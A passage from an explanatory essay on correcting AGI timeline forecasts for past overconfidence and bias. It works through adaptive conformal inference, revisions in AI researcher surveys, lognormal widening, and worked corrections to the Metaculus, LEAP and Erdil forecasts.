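METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. This affects how long the acceleration will last, because better models could then speed up research further. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's central judgment.

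In October 2026 Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. Both statements can be true. Sarma and colleagues point out that a laboratory may need more automation just to maintain its pace, for instance if new ideas are becoming harder to find.

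An industry's total can also grow at a rising rate when no single company does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate rose towards Anthropic's, even if neither company's growth sped up. Forecasts based on past totals would have been too low each year, but the error would shrink once Anthropic made up most of the revenue.

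The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a second one in 2026. How to correct an AGI forecast depends on which speed it assumes. A date based on the average speed since 2019 probably needs to move earlier, but one that already assumes a doubling since 2025 could be too early.

### Weighting recent errors

When errors drift, the simplest remedy is to give old ones less weight. The six benchmark errors from June 2022 and the end of 2025 average +0.58 in log-odds. If the forecaster halves an error's weight for each year it predates the newest errors, the average falls to +0.31, because the two large underestimates from 2022 then count for little.

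Giving recent errors more weight lets a forecaster adapt faster, but it shortens the effective record and makes the estimate noisier. If each error has λ times the weight of the next newer one, a long record carries about as much information as (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) equally weighted errors. That is 19 errors for λ = 0.9, just enough for a 90% interval, and only three for λ = 0.5.

Gibbs and Candès took a different approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method changes the coverage that the forecaster aims for after every outcome:

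α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the share of outcomes the forecaster is willing to miss in the long run, and α(t) is the share they aim to miss with the current interval. The term err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how quickly the method reacts.

Suppose the baker wants 80% intervals, so α is 0.20, and sets γ to 0.05. The ten original errors gave a conformal interval of 120 ± 14 loaves. On Saturday the bakery sells 140, which is a miss. α(t) falls to 0.20 + 0.05 × (0.20 − 1) = 0.16, so the baker now aims for 84% coverage. The new width comes from the error in position 11 × 0.84, rounded up, which is the tenth and largest. If the next point forecast is also 120, the interval is 120 ± 19 loaves. Each hit raises α(t) by 0.01, so four hits in a row bring it back to 0.20.

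Adding up the updates shows why this works in the long run. After T outcomes,

average miss rate = α + (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a version in which the interval becomes infinitely wide when α(t) falls to zero, so no more misses can occur until α(t) rises again. With the baker's settings, this means α(t) can never fall below −0.04, and the miss rate can exceed 20% by at most 4.8/T. After 100 outcomes, the miss rate is at most about 25%, however the distribution of errors changes. After one outcome, the limit is meaningless because 4.8/T is 480%.

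*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) emphasises that the guarantee depends on learning the true value after each prediction. AGI will provide only one such value, and by then nobody will need another interval. Even for events that recur, long lead times delay the feedback. Someone who made one ten-year forecast every year from 2026 would learn the first outcome in 2036 and the hundredth in 2135.

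With a larger γ, the method reacts faster but can meet the target with useless intervals. With γ = 1, a single miss moves α(t) from 0.20 to −0.60, so the next four intervals are infinitely wide and the fifth is a normal 80% interval again. Even if every normal interval misses, the forecaster reaches 80% coverage, because the four infinite intervals always contain the outcome. Critics have raised a milder version of this concern, that the method may only compensate for past mistakes without learning the right width. A later version chooses the speed of adjustment from the data. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) tested it and found coverage close to 90% at nearly all settings of α(t), which suggests that it did more than compensate for past mistakes.

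A forecaster could run the method on a steady supply of benchmark questions and apply the resulting adjustment to an AGI interval. The adjustment would stay up to date as forecasters and AI change, but applying it to AGI would still assume that forecasters are similarly overconfident on both kinds of question.

### Revisions in place of outcomes

Although no AGI forecast has resolved, forecasters have changed their dates many times, and these changes can reveal bias. Suppose somebody gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2040. Next year's news could raise that to 55% or lower it to 25%. If the two are equally likely, the average is still 40%. But if the forecaster expects the average to be 50%, they already have reason to say 50% today. In symbols, a rational probability P satisfies

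P(t) = E[P(t+1)]

where E is the expectation given everything known at time t. Revisions then have no predictable direction, and one revision doesn't help to predict the next. If a forecaster keeps moving the same way, they may be reacting too slowly to news.

Forecast dates are harder to interpret than probabilities for two reasons. The rule that revisions should average zero applies to the mean date, while surveys usually report the median. Revisions can also be lopsided. Suppose that in nine years out of ten there is no breakthrough and a forecaster moves the expected date one year later, while in the tenth a breakthrough moves it nine years earlier. The revisions average zero, but most are towards later dates, so counting how many go each way would wrongly suggest a bias.

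Forecast dates also move later as time passes, because each year without AGI rules out an early arrival. One group of experts surveyed in 2012–13 gave median answers of a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2065, according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). If they had learned nothing by 2022 except that such AI had not arrived, their median would have moved to the old 55th percentile, about 2043. A median that stays at the same date for a decade therefore reflects some evidence for earlier arrival.

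### AGI dates in surveys of researchers

The table shows the date by which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" in successive surveys. The later surveys defined this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is stricter than AGI as defined here because it includes physical work. The first survey asked about most human professions, so its date is not directly comparable with the later ones.

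| Survey | Median date | Wait from survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040 | 27 years |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 respondents in 2016 were 21% of the researchers invited. The dates for 2016, 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which processed all three in the same way. The 2022 survey originally reported 2059. Between 2016 and 2022, the date barely moved, while the wait fell by seven years. At least for the most distant question, this does not fit Alexander's suspicion that experts name the same comfortable wait whenever someone asks.

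The repeated survey's two revisions, of one year and 13 years, are weak evidence of bias, because two revisions would go in the same direction half the time even if each direction were equally likely. The second revision could also be a rational response to a surprise, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The date for a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027. The median on a separate question about automating all human occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, but those answers came from the same two surveys and followed the same news, so they add little independent evidence of bias.

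Changes in the sample could explain part of the 13-year shift, since most respondents differed from one survey to the next and researchers who joined the field during a boom may expect faster progress. The 2023 survey's larger sample made its estimate of the average answer more precise, but respondents still disagreed widely. Wording is a smaller concern here because the repeated surveys kept the main question. Differences in wording do mean that the jump from 2040 to 2061 can't be read as a revision, since Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing alone shifts answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

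The best way to remove the effect of sampling is to ask the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that did this with 49 respondents from 2016, apparently for the first time in AI forecasting. The survey also shows that forecasts for specific tasks can be only loosely connected to the overall date. Respondents in 2019 expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, rather than 2059 as in the 2016 survey, yet the median date for AI that outperforms people at everything was almost unchanged. Either the respondents thought that other tasks would delay the overall date, or they had not taken progress in language into account when they answered the broader question.

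If researchers do react too slowly, the 2023 revision was only part of the move they needed to make. Suppose they made a fraction k of it. The remaining move is then

13 × (1 − k)/k years

If k is 0.8, the median would move about three years earlier, to 2044. If k is 0.5, it would move 13 years earlier, to 2034. Estimating k from how strongly each revision predicts the next would take a long series of revisions, and two are far too few.

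An average forecast can also move slowly when every forecaster is rational. If some researchers study a new result this year and others next year, the average will move in the same direction twice. Someone who relies on the average should then correct it, even though no individual forecast is biased.

Sarma and colleagues find that forecasting platforms and models based on computing power, like surveys, have moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this agreement as a strong signal. But the same few advances in AI shifted all of these forecasts, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. And if forecasters have now fully accounted for the recent advances, the past shift towards earlier dates doesn't imply another one.

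Some of the forecasters who follow AI most closely have revised in both directions. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. By August 2026, he gave a 50% chance that before 2029 AI would be good enough for a company to replace all its human researchers. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Kokotajlo and the rest of the team expected this in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The milestones differ slightly, so the dates aren't perfectly comparable. But anyone who had treated the 2025 revision as a trend and added a few more years would have moved the date the wrong way.

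## What the correction does to the probability of AGI by a given date

Widening a distribution of AGI dates without moving its median raises the probability of AGI by any date before the median and lowers it for any date after the median. Both probabilities move towards 50%. This is true of a distribution of any shape.

### Why widening pulls probabilities towards 50%

Let T be the wait for AGI, m the median wait and F(t) the probability that AGI arrives within t years. Widening by a factor c, where c is greater than 1, puts every possible arrival c times as far from the median, so a wait of T years becomes m + c(T − m). The new wait is at most t exactly when the old wait was at most m + (t − m)/c. The new probability is therefore

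F_new(t) = F(m + (t − m)/c)

The point m + (t − m)/c lies between t and the median m, so the correction moves the probability of AGI by t toward 50% but never past it. It raises the probability if t is earlier than the median and lowers it if t is later. The probability stays the same only if t is the median or the forecaster gave no probability to the dates between t and that point.

The proof works on any scale that keeps dates in order, including a logarithmic one. On a log scale, widening turns a wait of T into m × (T/m)^c. This suits waiting-time ratios, because half the forecast wait and twice the forecast wait then count as errors of the same size. If the logarithm of the wait follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the wait itself is lognormal, and

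F(t) = Φ(ln(t/m)/s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and s is the log spread.

A forecaster with a median of 10 years and a log spread of 0.6 has an 80% interval from 4.6 to 22 years. If this person's past 80% intervals contained only 56% of outcomes, the log spread should be widened by a factor of about 1.67, to 1.0, and the interval then runs from 2.8 to 36 years. This raises the probability of AGI within five years from 12% to 24%. The calculation divides ln(5/10), which is −0.69, by the log spread. The result is −1.16 with the original spread and −0.69 with the wider one, and the normal distribution converts these to 12% and 24%.

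| AGI arrives | Log spread 0.6 | Log spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 12% | 24% |
| In 5 to 10 years | 38% | 26% |
| In 10 to 20 years | 38% | 26% |
| After 20 years | 12% | 24% |

The correction lowers the chance of AGI within 20 years from 88% to 76%, so the chance of a later arrival doubles from 12% to 24%. The chance of an early arrival also doubles. If the median is 3 years, however, five years is past the median, and the same widening lowers the five-year chance from 80% to 70%. Two people with the same record of overconfidence should therefore change their five-year probabilities in opposite directions if one expects AGI in 3 years and the other in 10.

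When the distribution is normal on the chosen scale, the forecaster can correct a probability p without knowing the date it refers to:

p_new = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/c)

| Stated probability | After widening by 1.67 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 25% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 66% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 99% | 92% |

The correction changes small probabilities the most in proportion to their size. They are also the least reliable, because the increase from 1% to 8% depends on the thin tails of a normal distribution, and a forecaster rarely has enough past errors to check the tails.

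### Adding a shift for past bias

Recentring multiplies the median wait by a waiting-time ratio. The table applies four ratios to the wider version of the ten-year forecast (log spread 1.0). The last column lists the AI forecasts each ratio comes from.

| Ratio | New median | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Where the ratio comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 years | 43% | 89% | Milestones from the 2016 survey that AI had reached by 2023 |
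| 1.0 | 10 years | 24% | 76% | No correction for bias |
| 1.2 | 12 years | 19% | 70% | The 2016 survey with open forecasts counted |
| 1.5 | 15 years | 14% | 61% | *AI 2027*, at 65% of its predicted pace |

Widening the interval alone added 12 points to the chance of AGI within five years. Using a ratio of 0.6 instead of 1.5 changes that chance by 29 points. The same survey can give 43% or 19%, depending on whether the forecaster counts the milestones that AI had not yet reached. A ratio of about 1.6 would cancel the effect of widening on the five-year chance and return it to 12%, but the chance of a wait longer than 20 years would still be far higher than before.

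The AI Futures Project has applied this kind of shift to its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026 it calculated that, at 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July its preliminary estimate of the pace was 75%, a ratio of 1.3, which would put the same events between August 2027 and December 2028. Five months of new data had moved the end of the period forward by more than half a year. The project did not treat the ratio as a complete forecast, because it also expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly in future.

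A forecaster can go wrong by revising the whole wait for AGI when the evidence concerns only part of it. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes this objection to forecasts that became much shorter after METR's report on Anthropic. The report measured progress towards automating AI research. Many people with late AGI dates accept that this automation could come soon, but think the next stage will be slow because AI will need data from outside AI research. If someone expects three years until AI can automate AI research and seven more until AGI, halving the first wait cuts the total from 10 years to 8.5, whereas halving both cuts it to 5. Tadepalli has not settled whether the second stage will be slow, but evidence about the first stage should not shorten the second unless there is a reason to link them.

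### Calendar years and ratios

In the opening example, the median was 10 years away, and stretching the 80% interval by half in calendar years moved its ends from 4 and 24 years away to 1 and 31. Stretching it by half on a log scale moves them to 2.5 and 37 years away, so the same correction widens the interval less at the early end and more at the late end.

A wide distribution over calendar years can also put probability on dates that have already passed. Suppose the wait follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years, and the forecaster doubles its standard deviation from 5 years to 10. The probability of a wait under five years rises from 16% to 31%, but 16 points of that 31% fall on past dates, when AGI did not arrive. The forecaster has to remove those points and scale up the remaining distribution so that it adds to 100%. The table shows the results after this step, with a third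 row for a standard deviation of 20 years.

| Standard deviation | Share removed | Median | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 10.1 years | 14% | 98% |
| 10 years | 16% | 12.0 years | 18% | 81% |
| 20 years | 31% | 17.9 years | 13% | 55% |

Once the past dates are removed, widening the interval raises the five-year chance only from 14% to 18%, and widening it further lowers the chance to 13%. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only if the median stays in place. Removing the past dates unintentionally moved the median later. Published medians also move later when early dates pass without AGI, as the median from the 2012–13 survey would have.

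Some forecasts can be sensibly widened only on a log scale. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that it will take less than 2 years to get from AGI to an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year, a 50% chance that it will take less than 10, and a 75% chance that it will take less than 50. Each of these times is five times the one before. Widening the range by 1.67 on a log scale gives quartiles of about 8 months and 146 years. Widening it by the same factor in calendar years would put the lower quartile at −3.3 years, so the more advanced AI would arrive before AGI.

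On the log scale, a large spread makes AGI too likely in the immediate future. With a median of 10 years, the chance of AGI within a year is 1% at a log spread of 1.0 but 12% at 2.0. The better scale is the one on which past errors were about the same size at every lead time. The log scale fits if ten-year forecasts miss by ten times as many years as one-year forecasts. A mistake that moves every date by the same amount, such as an error in measuring today's models that shifts them all by eight months, is better modeled on the calendar scale.

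### Extra uncertainty inside a model

Widening the intervals on the parts of a forecast, instead of on the final date, can also move the median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* notes that setting every parameter in the project's model to its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of many simulations.

A simple two-part model shows how a wider spread can move the median arrival date of AGI later or earlier. If AGI needs two independent abilities, each with a median wait of 10 years, it arrives with the later of the two. The median wait for AGI is then the time by which each ability has a 71% chance of having arrived (0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5), which is 13.9 years at a log spread of 0.6 and 17.2 years at 1.0. If there are instead two independent routes to AGI, each with a median wait of 10 years, and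 either is enough, AGI arrives with the earlier one. The median then falls from 7.2 years to 5.8 as the log spread grows from 0.6 to 1.0.

More uncertainty about independent parts therefore makes the median date later if AGI needs all of them, and earlier if any one is enough. A forecaster can't determine from past errors on separate benchmarks whether AGI needs all the parts or just one, so it is safer to apply the correction once, to the final distribution, than to each input.

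### Three current forecasts

At some point between July and October 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus's main AGI question gave a median date of 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance by 26 March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, criticises the question's four conditions as too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. They include general robotic abilities, which AGI as defined here does not require. But they leave out long independent projects and new scientific insights, so a system could meet them without being able to do most remote jobs. In February 2026, the forecast on the same question was 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, each two years later than a year before. By the autumn, both dates had moved earlier again.

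The LEAP panel gave much later dates in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and their median date, on the same assumption, was 2047.

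Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel's summary doesn't define full automation, which is a higher bar than AGI if it includes physical work.

The calculations behind the next table assume the following.

- Every wait starts at the end of 2026, as if each forecast dated from then, and a year without a month means the end of that year.
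- Waits are lognormal, with separate log spreads before and after the median to match the published quartiles. These are 1.7 and 1.4 for Metaculus, and 0.9 and 0.7 for the LEAP experts.
- Erdil's log spread is 1.0, which is a guess between the other two.
- Widening multiplies every log spread by 1.67. The last two columns also multiply the median wait by 0.6 or 1.5.
- The LEAP experts' 20% chance of no agreed AGI before 2100 stays fixed, so their other probabilities are 80% of what the dates alone would give.

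| Forecast | By the end of | Uncorrected | Widened | Widened, ratio 0.6 | Widened, ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2031 | 57% | 55% | 63% | 48% |
| Metaculus | 2046 | 88% | 76% | 83% | 70% |
| Erdil | 2031 | 15% | 27% | 38% | 19% |
| Erdil | 2046 | 64% | 58% | 70% | 49% |
| LEAP experts | 2031 | 3% | 12% | 19% | 8% |
| LEAP experts | 2046 | 34% | 36% | 49% | 28% |

Widening the intervals lowers both Metaculus probabilities, because both dates come after the Metaculus median. It raises both LEAP probabilities, because the LEAP experts' median is later than either date. Erdil's median falls between the two dates, so his probability rises for 2031 and falls for 2046. In every row, the choice between the two ratios changes the probability more than the widening does, though only slightly more for Metaculus in 2046 and LEAP in 2031. For 2031, the uncorrected forecasts differ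 by more than any of the corrections, partly because they define AGI in three different ways.

The Metaculus distribution probably should not be widened this much, because the factor was estimated from individuals' intervals and should be applied to individuals' forecasts. The distribution is already broad, partly because it combines about 1,900 people who disagree, and there is no evidence in the record that it is too narrow by that factor. Widening it would move the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving from June to early February 2027, which few people would accept.

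The LEAP figure for 2031 is also fragile because the experts' earliest published percentile is the 25th, at 2039, so the 3% comes only from the shape of the lognormal curve. A different curve through the same quartiles could easily give 1% or 6%, and the widened figure would change with it.

There is some reason to use a ratio below 1 for LEAP. In the same survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But that was one surprise over a few months, and the median AGI date is 24 years away.

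### When a forecast combines two scenarios

Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Patel reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. In such an explosion, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research again. Erdil doubts that this can go very far on a fixed supply of computing power and data.

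If full automation followed soon after an explosion, Erdil's probability for the end of 2031 would be at least 20%, instead of the 15% in the table. It might not, since it could also require robots and factories. But the two figures suggest a distribution with one cluster of dates in the next few years and another much later, which a single lognormal curve can't represent.

The theorem still holds for two clusters, but the results can be absurd. Widening by a factor of 1.67 on a log scale around a median of 2040 would move the date by which AGI has a 20% chance of arriving from the end of 2028 to mid-July 2027. A forecaster who thinks in scenarios should instead correct the probability of each scenario and the spread of dates within it. If Erdil's past forecasts had given too little weight to fast scenarios, the correction might raise the 20% to 30% and leave the dates unchanged.

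The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is close to the fast scenario. Lifland and colleagues report that its members give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. A forecaster in the middle of that range has a median about one year away. With a log spread of 0.6, that forecaster would give a 0.4% chance that this AI will not have arrived by the end of 2031. Widening the spread to 1.0 raises that chance to 5%.

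These forecasters have recent evidence that their distributions were too narrow, centred on progress that was too slow, or both. They infer from METR's report that AI's help has made current progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Widening that model's distribution by a factor of 1.67 would have raised the chance to about 15%. Moving its centre towards faster progress would also have raised the chance, so a single miss can't show which correction the model needed.

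They then estimated when AI will be good enough for a company to replace its human researchers. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. That range should not be read as a prediction interval, because it doesn't account for past forecast errors, and the methods share much of their evidence, so they could all be wrong together.

### Does uncertainty favour early dates?

People sometimes argue that AGI could come soon because nobody can forecast it well. Widening the prediction interval supports this argument for dates before the median. Someone with a median of 10 years and a log spread of 0.6 gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving within five years, and learning that such forecasts are overconfident is a good reason to raise that to 24%. This also doubles the estimated chance that a safeguard that takes five years to build will be too late.

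The correction also raises the probability of a long wait. The same person gives a 3% chance to a wait of more than 30 years, and the correction raises it to 14%. A sceptic could cite the same poor forecasts, with equal justification, to argue that AGI may be much further away than people think. The mean wait also rises, from 12.0 years to 16.5, because the late tail of a lognormal distribution covers many more years than the early one.

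The argument is weakest for people who already expect AGI very soon. If their median is one year away, uncertainty about the forecast is mainly a reason to give more probability to later dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, treats the 2027 forecasts this way, putting the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warning against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. But Mowshowitz also thinks it is a mistake to give it almost no chance. When growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration can change the date a lot, so a plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

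Averaging the forecasts of experts who disagree has much the same effect as widening a single forecast. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, one with a median of 5 years and the other with a median of 20, each with a log spread of 0.6. Averaging their probabilities gives 26% within 5 years and 74% within 20. A single forecast with a median of 10 years and a log spread of 1.0 gives almost the same probabilities. Widening the average again to allow for the experts' disagreement would count that disagreement twice.

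80,000 Hours draws the more limited conclusion that unreliable forecasts neither rule AGI in nor rule it out before 2030, which does follow from a wide distribution. It then compares AGI to an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode, and argues that it would be foolish to do nothing because the other 70% disagree. That argument depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, and it would apply even if the 30% figure were exactly right and needed no widening. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about defence planners, who prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are.

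These reasons for preparing early hold even if AGI probably won't come early. A forecaster who moves the median earlier because early AGI would be dangerous is confusing how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. Only evidence of bias, such as a waiting-time ratio that has stayed below 1 for similar forecasts, is a reason to move the median.

### The chance that AGI never arrives

A lognormal distribution assumes that AGI will arrive eventually, and widening it does not change that. To allow for the possibility that it never does, a forecaster can write

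F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t)

where q is the probability that AGI never arrives and G(t) is the probability that it arrives within t years if it arrives at all. Widening G around its own median now pulls F towards half of 1 − q instead of towards 50%. The LEAP experts' 80% works in the same way, so widening pulls their probabilities towards 40%, which is why their figure for 2046 rose only from 34% to 36%. It also means that their overall probability of AGI does not reach 50% in 2050. On the fitted curve, it does so around 2057. (Both dates are approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.)

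We can't estimate q from past forecast errors. Every completed error comes from an event that happened, so a record of completed errors would contain no example of "never" even if many of the predicted events were impossible. Including forecasts of events that haven't happened yet helps us estimate how late events tend to be, but not how many will never happen. In the 2016 survey, an estimated 38% of milestones still hadn't arrived at 1.2 times the forecast wait. Some of those may arrive at twice the forecast wait, some at fifty times, and some never. The data are the same in each case until more of the milestones arrive.

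A record that runs to time t shows only that q is at most 1 − F(t). If 76% of comparable events had happened within 20 years, the share that never happen could be anything from zero to 24%, and a forecaster could find a curve G to fit each value.

Some other kinds of records include failures, such as the curriculum teams that gave up. Work on a technology seldom ends so clearly. Interest may fade for decades and then return, and nobody can declare AGI abandoned for good while anyone is still able to work on it.

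Forecasters therefore have to ask about q separately, as the LEAP survey partly did. Its remaining 20% covers AGI after 2100, AGI that never arrives, and AI that meets the definition even though most of the panel disagrees that it does. A higher figure would need reasons from outside the record of errors, such as a lasting worldwide ban, a catastrophe that ends AI research or a physical limit on what machines can do. Raising the figure to 40% would cut the LEAP experts' widened probability of AGI by 2031 from 12% to 9%, and by 2046 from 36% to 27%.
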